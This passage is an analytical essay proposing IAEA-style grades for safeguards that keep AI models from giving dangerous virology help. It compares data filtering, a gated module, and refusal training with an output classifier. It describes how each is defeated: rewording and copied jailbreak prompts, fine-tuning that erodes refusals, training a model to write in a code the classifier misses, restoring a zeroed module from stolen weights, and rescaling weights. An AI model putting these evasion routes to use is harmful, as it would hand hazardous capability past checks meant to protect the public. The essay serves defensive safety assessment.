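- **The guarded service.** A company hosts this model too, but it learned about dangerous viruses along with everything else. Fine-tuning taught it to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate classifier checks each answer before the user sees it.

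### Self-containment

The IAEA separates categories A, B and C by what moves, which has no clear meaning in software, but its criteria about signals still apply. A protection that needs no trigger can get an A. A protection whose trigger is inside the weights gets a B/C, because without a clear meaning for movement the label can't be more exact. A protection started by an outside signal gets a D if it meets the IAEA's other conditions, and otherwise it counts as active.

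The filtered model gets an A. No component has to detect or respond to a dangerous question, because the network is in the same state whatever the user asks.

The module service gets a D because, after an approved laboratory has used the module, the service needs a signal from an account system outside the network to switch it off before the next customer's request. The grade depends on the module being off by default and the reset being automatic. Staff approve laboratories by hand, but this turns the capability on, and the IAEA rules out manual action only for starting a protection. If the module stayed on until the account system intervened, the protection would be active.

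The guarded service needs two grades, one for refusal training and one for the classifier. A reactor system takes the category of the least self-contained component that it needs in order to work, but here either protection can stop a dangerous answer without the other. Refusal training gets B/C because the request itself triggers it. The classifier gets a D, provided that the service sends text only with the classifier's approval.

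### Recovery cost

Published tests are too few and too different for a precise scale, so four rough levels will have to do:

- **Minimal:** a changed setting, a copied prompt or a short run of fine-tuning on data that anyone can get.
- **Low:** material and skill that a motivated amateur could find.
- **Moderate:** scarce material, a false identity good enough to pass checks, or weeks of skilled work.
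- **High:** an effort comparable to the original training.

The cost of attacking the filtered model is moderate, and almost all of it is for data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* costs less than $100, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. *Deep Ignorance* estimates that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert help. If the missing material were as easy to download as viral protein sequences, the cost grade would be low.

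The module service's grade of "moderate" is a guess. An attacker needs no data or computing power, only an approved account, and there are no published measurements of how hard it is to get one under false pretences. A company that approves anyone with a university email address should enter "low".

Refusal training gets "low" because an amateur can often reword a request until the model complies. The classifier gets "moderate" because participants in Anthropic's bounty programme spent about 43 working weeks on the company's best system and found one strategy that got answers to most of their test questions.

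None of the protections earns "high".

| Situation | Filtered model | Module service | Guarded service: refusal training | Guarded service: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | A, moderate | D, moderate | B/C, low | D, moderate |
| Determined user's prompts | A, moderate | D, moderate | B/C, minimal | D, moderate |
| Added search tool | A, low | D, low | B/C, low | D, moderate |
| Fine-tuning | A, moderate | D, moderate | B/C, minimal | D, moderate |
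| Release or theft of the weights | A, moderate | A, minimal | B/C, minimal | Gone |

Each row after the first makes one change to the system as deployed.

### How four changes affect the grades

**Prompts.** Clever wording does little against the filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* tried prompts with 16 worked questions and answers, and computer-optimised strings of text. The filtered models withstood the strings better, on average, than models with circuit breaking did, but withstood the worked examples less well than those models. In the module service, no wording can turn the module on if the switch depends only on the account. If the company instead judged from the request whether someone was a real vaccine researcher, a user could turn the module on by lying.

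Refusal training drops to minimal because a determined user can copy a prompt that worked for someone else. The classifier stays at moderate, but the bounty counted only strategies that worked on most of the questions, so someone who wants a single answer may need less time.

Adding a search tool weakens the two systems that lack the knowledge more than the one that has it. An attacker who fine-tunes the filtered model needs a collection of relevant texts. With a search tool, the model needs only the paper that answers the question, which the tool finds. The filtered model's letter stays at A because it describes the weights, but the recovery cost falls to low. The module service is presumably weakened in the same way, although Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model with its module off can use papers in the prompt. Pasting in a paper by hand has the same effect, except that the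 user has to find the paper.

The guarded service hardly changes, because its model already knew the subject and the classifier checks the answer wherever the facts came from. Siddiqui and colleagues likewise consider controls around the model best suited to handling harmful answers that it assembles from harmless parts.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company hosting a filtered model could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else. This would be the module service with a database in place of the module, and its grade would also be D.

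Suppose the two companies let customers fine-tune their hosted models. The filtered model's grade stays the same, because anyone who downloaded it could already fine-tune it. The module service's grade stays at moderate, because GRAM with its module off resisted relearning about as well as filtering did in the tests so far. The grade for refusal training drops to minimal, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can erode it.

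Fine-tuning does not change the classifier, which is a separate program. But a customer might train the model to write in a code the classifier has never seen, which would lower the recovery cost. The table's grade of "D, moderate" assumes that the company screens customers' training data for this.

If the weights are released or stolen, the filtered model's grade doesn't change, because its developer had to allow for this from the start. The guarded service loses its classifier, which stays on the company's servers. Only its refusals remain, and someone with the weights can remove those with little effort.

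The module service's stolen files still contain the virology module, multiplied by zero, and the thief can restore it by changing the zero to a one. Yet under the 1991 tests, the protection rises from category D to category A. There are no longer any approved laboratories to serve, so nothing has to switch the module off or keep it off, which makes the protection completely self-contained by those tests.

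If the company deletes the module and publishes the rest, the letter is again A, but the recovery cost is moderate, as for the filtered model. The company also has to protect any earlier copies. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing versions of a model from before and after a removal can reveal what the developer removed.

### What a grade has to name

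"A, moderate" and "A, low" can both describe the same filtered model, depending on whether it can search the web. A grade therefore means nothing until the developer has stated four things:

- **The feature.** The guarded service has no single grade, because its refusals and its classifier differ on both measures.
- **The hazard.** A filter for virology texts earns no grade at all for computer hacking.
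- **The boundary.** The filtered model's weights contain little about dangerous viruses, but the weights together with a search tool can supply a good deal.
- **The permitted changes.** The module service's recovery cost is moderate while the company holds the weights and minimal once someone steals them.

A usable label for the filtered model might read: "Knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses, absent through data filtering; covers the weights and the user's wording, without outside documents; tested against fine-tuning on 305 million tokens; A, moderate, October 2026." The wording is clumsy, but a shorter label would leave out something that can change the grade.

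*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* has a similar rule. It ties any claim that a model has forgotten something to a particular part of the system, the place where the information was stored, the change made and the evidence. The result does not cover untested components. The IAEA likewise considers the term "fail-safe" meaningful only for a stated kind of failure.

### The case for one scale

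Developers already make claims about what their models cannot do, but they use the same terms differently. Lee and colleagues note that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. The nuclear industry had this problem in 1988, and the IAEA hoped that agreed definitions would reduce confusion, help designers think clearly and make the industry more credible to the public. AI developers could benefit in the same ways.

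A common scale would also make labels less misleading. A developer can now say that a model "cannot" help with a virus when it has only learned to refuse. If the developer also had to report "B/C, low", readers could tell the difference. Even accurate figures mislead when developers choose which ones to report. The 7,000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured sounds much better than the 13-fold advantage their model had under fine-tuning. Both numbers are correct, but a company would have reason to publish only the first.

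The most persuasive argument is that having to justify a grade can improve a design. An engineer who has to justify the module service's D will notice that the restriction depends entirely on the account system. She might then suggest running two copies of the model and deleting the module from the public one. This would require hosting a second model, but the public copy would rise to an A, and a mistake in the account system could no longer switch on the module in that copy.

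Critics can object that readers will take the letter for a mark of quality, even more readily than they do the word "passive". The stolen module has an A, and a developer could truthfully advertise an A for a filter that someone with the right data can easily reverse. This is a good reason never to publish the letter without the recovery cost, but it does not count against publishing the two together.

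### The case against one scale

The IAEA's category letters fit badly here. Once B and C are merged, the categories only distinguish protections with no trigger, an internal trigger or an external trigger, and plain words would work just as well for that. Defenders of the letters can answer that the IAEA left room for other categories, but they would do better to ask the underlying questions without assigning letters.

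The two measures rank refusal training and the classifier in opposite orders, which is a harder problem. Putting both measures on one scale would require deciding how many weeks of an attacker's work equal one letter, and there is no sensible way to decide that.

One might hope that the letter at least predicts the cost, so that a capability absent from the weights is always slow to restore. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that it is not. One of their examples is a model with only two weights, a and b:

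output = a · b · x

The capability to restore is output = x, which requires a · b = 1. If a = 0, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about x. The error to reduce in training is ½(ab − 1)², and each step changes a weight in proportion to the slope of this error:

slope for a = (ab − 1) · b  
slope for b = (ab − 1) · a

Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1. The slope for a is −1 and the slope for b is 0, so one step of size 1 raises a to 1 and fully restores the capability. If the developer instead releases the model with a = 0 and b = 0, both slopes are zero and this kind of training never changes either value. The two models give the same outputs and contain equally little knowledge, but this training restores the capability only in the first.

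Rosati and colleagues also tested this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Without any data or training, they rescaled some of the weights, which left every output unchanged but affected how the model learns. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology questions, the accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
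| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it slower to learn than the ordinary filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply artifacts" of how the weights are scaled.

That goes too far, because the rescaled filtered model still trailed by six points on the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge. The comparison is also uneven, since only the filtered model was rescaled. Each attack was run only three times, and 293 steps is about 3% of the 10,000 in the original experiment. Still, the result shows that the number of fine-tuning steps is a poor basis for a grade. The filtered model keeps its grade of "moderate" because that grade depends on the price of data, which rescaling does not affect.

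The relation also fails in the other direction, because a suppressed capability can be hard to restore. *DETER* (2026) applies suppression during pretraining instead of afterwards to make it resist tampering. It cites evidence that safeguards generally withstand fine-tuning better when developers introduce them earlier.

Estimates of recovery costs also go out of date. Maiwald and colleagues priced an H100 chip at $4 an hour, and at half that rate their attacks would cost half as much. They think cheaper methods may exist, such as editing the weights directly. *DETER* notes that stronger fine-tuning has substantially reduced the durability that earlier papers reported, so a grade can fall even if the model and prices stay the same.

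The best approach is to treat the effort needed to restore a missing ability as a measurement taken on a particular date. The IAEA accepted "fault-tolerant" only as a relative term for comparing two specific designs. Testers could similarly report that restoring an ability took ten times as much data in one model as in another under the same attack. Rosati and colleagues add that testers should state which weights the attacker could train, which algorithm the attacker used, how much the attack was tuned, and how the released weights were scaled. With those details, others can repeat the test when better attacks appear.

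Developers need a common language, as supporters of a single scale argue, but their critics are right that one number or letter would mislead. A pair of grades with a date and a stated scope keeps nearly all the benefit of a common language and avoids most of the risk of misleading people.

### Layers of protection

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining safeguards because each kind has its own weakness. A second safeguard adds less protection if the same thing can defeat both.

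Suppose refusal training lets through one disguised request in 10 and the classifier one in 100. If the failures are independent, one request in 1,000 gets past both. But if every disguise that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, one in 100 gets past both, and refusal training adds no protection. Some overlap is likely, because wording that hides the harm from the model could also hide it from Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal values.

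Repeated attempts reduce the benefit further. At one success in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Layers are therefore worth more when the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

A backup does not make the first layer fail-safe. The IAEA does not use that term when a failure leads to safety only indirectly, through a redundant system. If the classifier crashes and the service keeps sending answers, the classifier has not failed safely, even though the model's refusals may still stop dangerous answers.

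An assessor can judge a combination of safeguards by listing the events that might defeat each layer and counting two layers only for events that leave both intact. For the guarded service, fine-tuning removes the refusals but leaves the classifier, so having both is useful. Theft of the weights removes the classifier, the account checks and the monitoring at once. It leaves only the refusals, which the thief can remove with a little more work, so one theft could leave almost no protection even if the company lists five safeguards.

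Filtering and circuit breaking make a better pair for an open-weight model, because both are in the weights and a different attack defeats each. The combined attack that defeated both in *Deep Ignorance* first removes the circuit breaking by fine-tuning, then supplies in the prompt the information that filtering kept out.

If a filter were added under the guarded service, the classifier would compensate for the filter's weakness to search tools while the company held the weights, and the filter's effect would remain if the weights were stolen. But the approved laboratories would also lose the filtered knowledge unless the company supplied it from a database.

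### Grades in a safety case

A grade belongs among the claims in a safety case. The developer can use it to state in one line which protection they rely on, for what hazard and within what limits, and reviewers can then ask for the evidence.

Naming the boundary of the claim would have helped with some of the faults recorded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, including an incomplete main claim and poorly defined terms. It would not have helped with the unresolved defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument, because naming a claim's boundary does not show that the claim is true.

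A developer could also use the grades to decide when to reopen a safety case. According to Lee and colleagues, a traditional case stays largely settled until the next design change or round of certification. But an AI application may be built on another company's model, which can change without notice. Any of the four changes in the table would be a reason to regrade the system, as would a new version of the underlying model.

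*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes an example safety case about scheming. One of the open doubts, rated high, is that tools, supporting software, memory or accumulated context might add abilities that the tested model lacked. A grade for the weights alone would miss this doubt. The paper considers many such doubts fatal to a case that depends on inability alone, but less serious where the case relies mainly on controls, and it sees a strong case for dropping the inability argument. A company that hosts its model can do that, but the developer of an open-weight model has few controls to rely on, so its inability argument has to be sufficient by itself.

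A grade cannot replace an estimate of how much harm the capability would do, a decision about how much risk is acceptable, or the recovery tests. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that attacks by researchers, such as those tests, give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. A developer who enters "moderate" is reporting the result of the best attack that anyone has tried, so a reviewer should ask who tried, for how long and with what budget.
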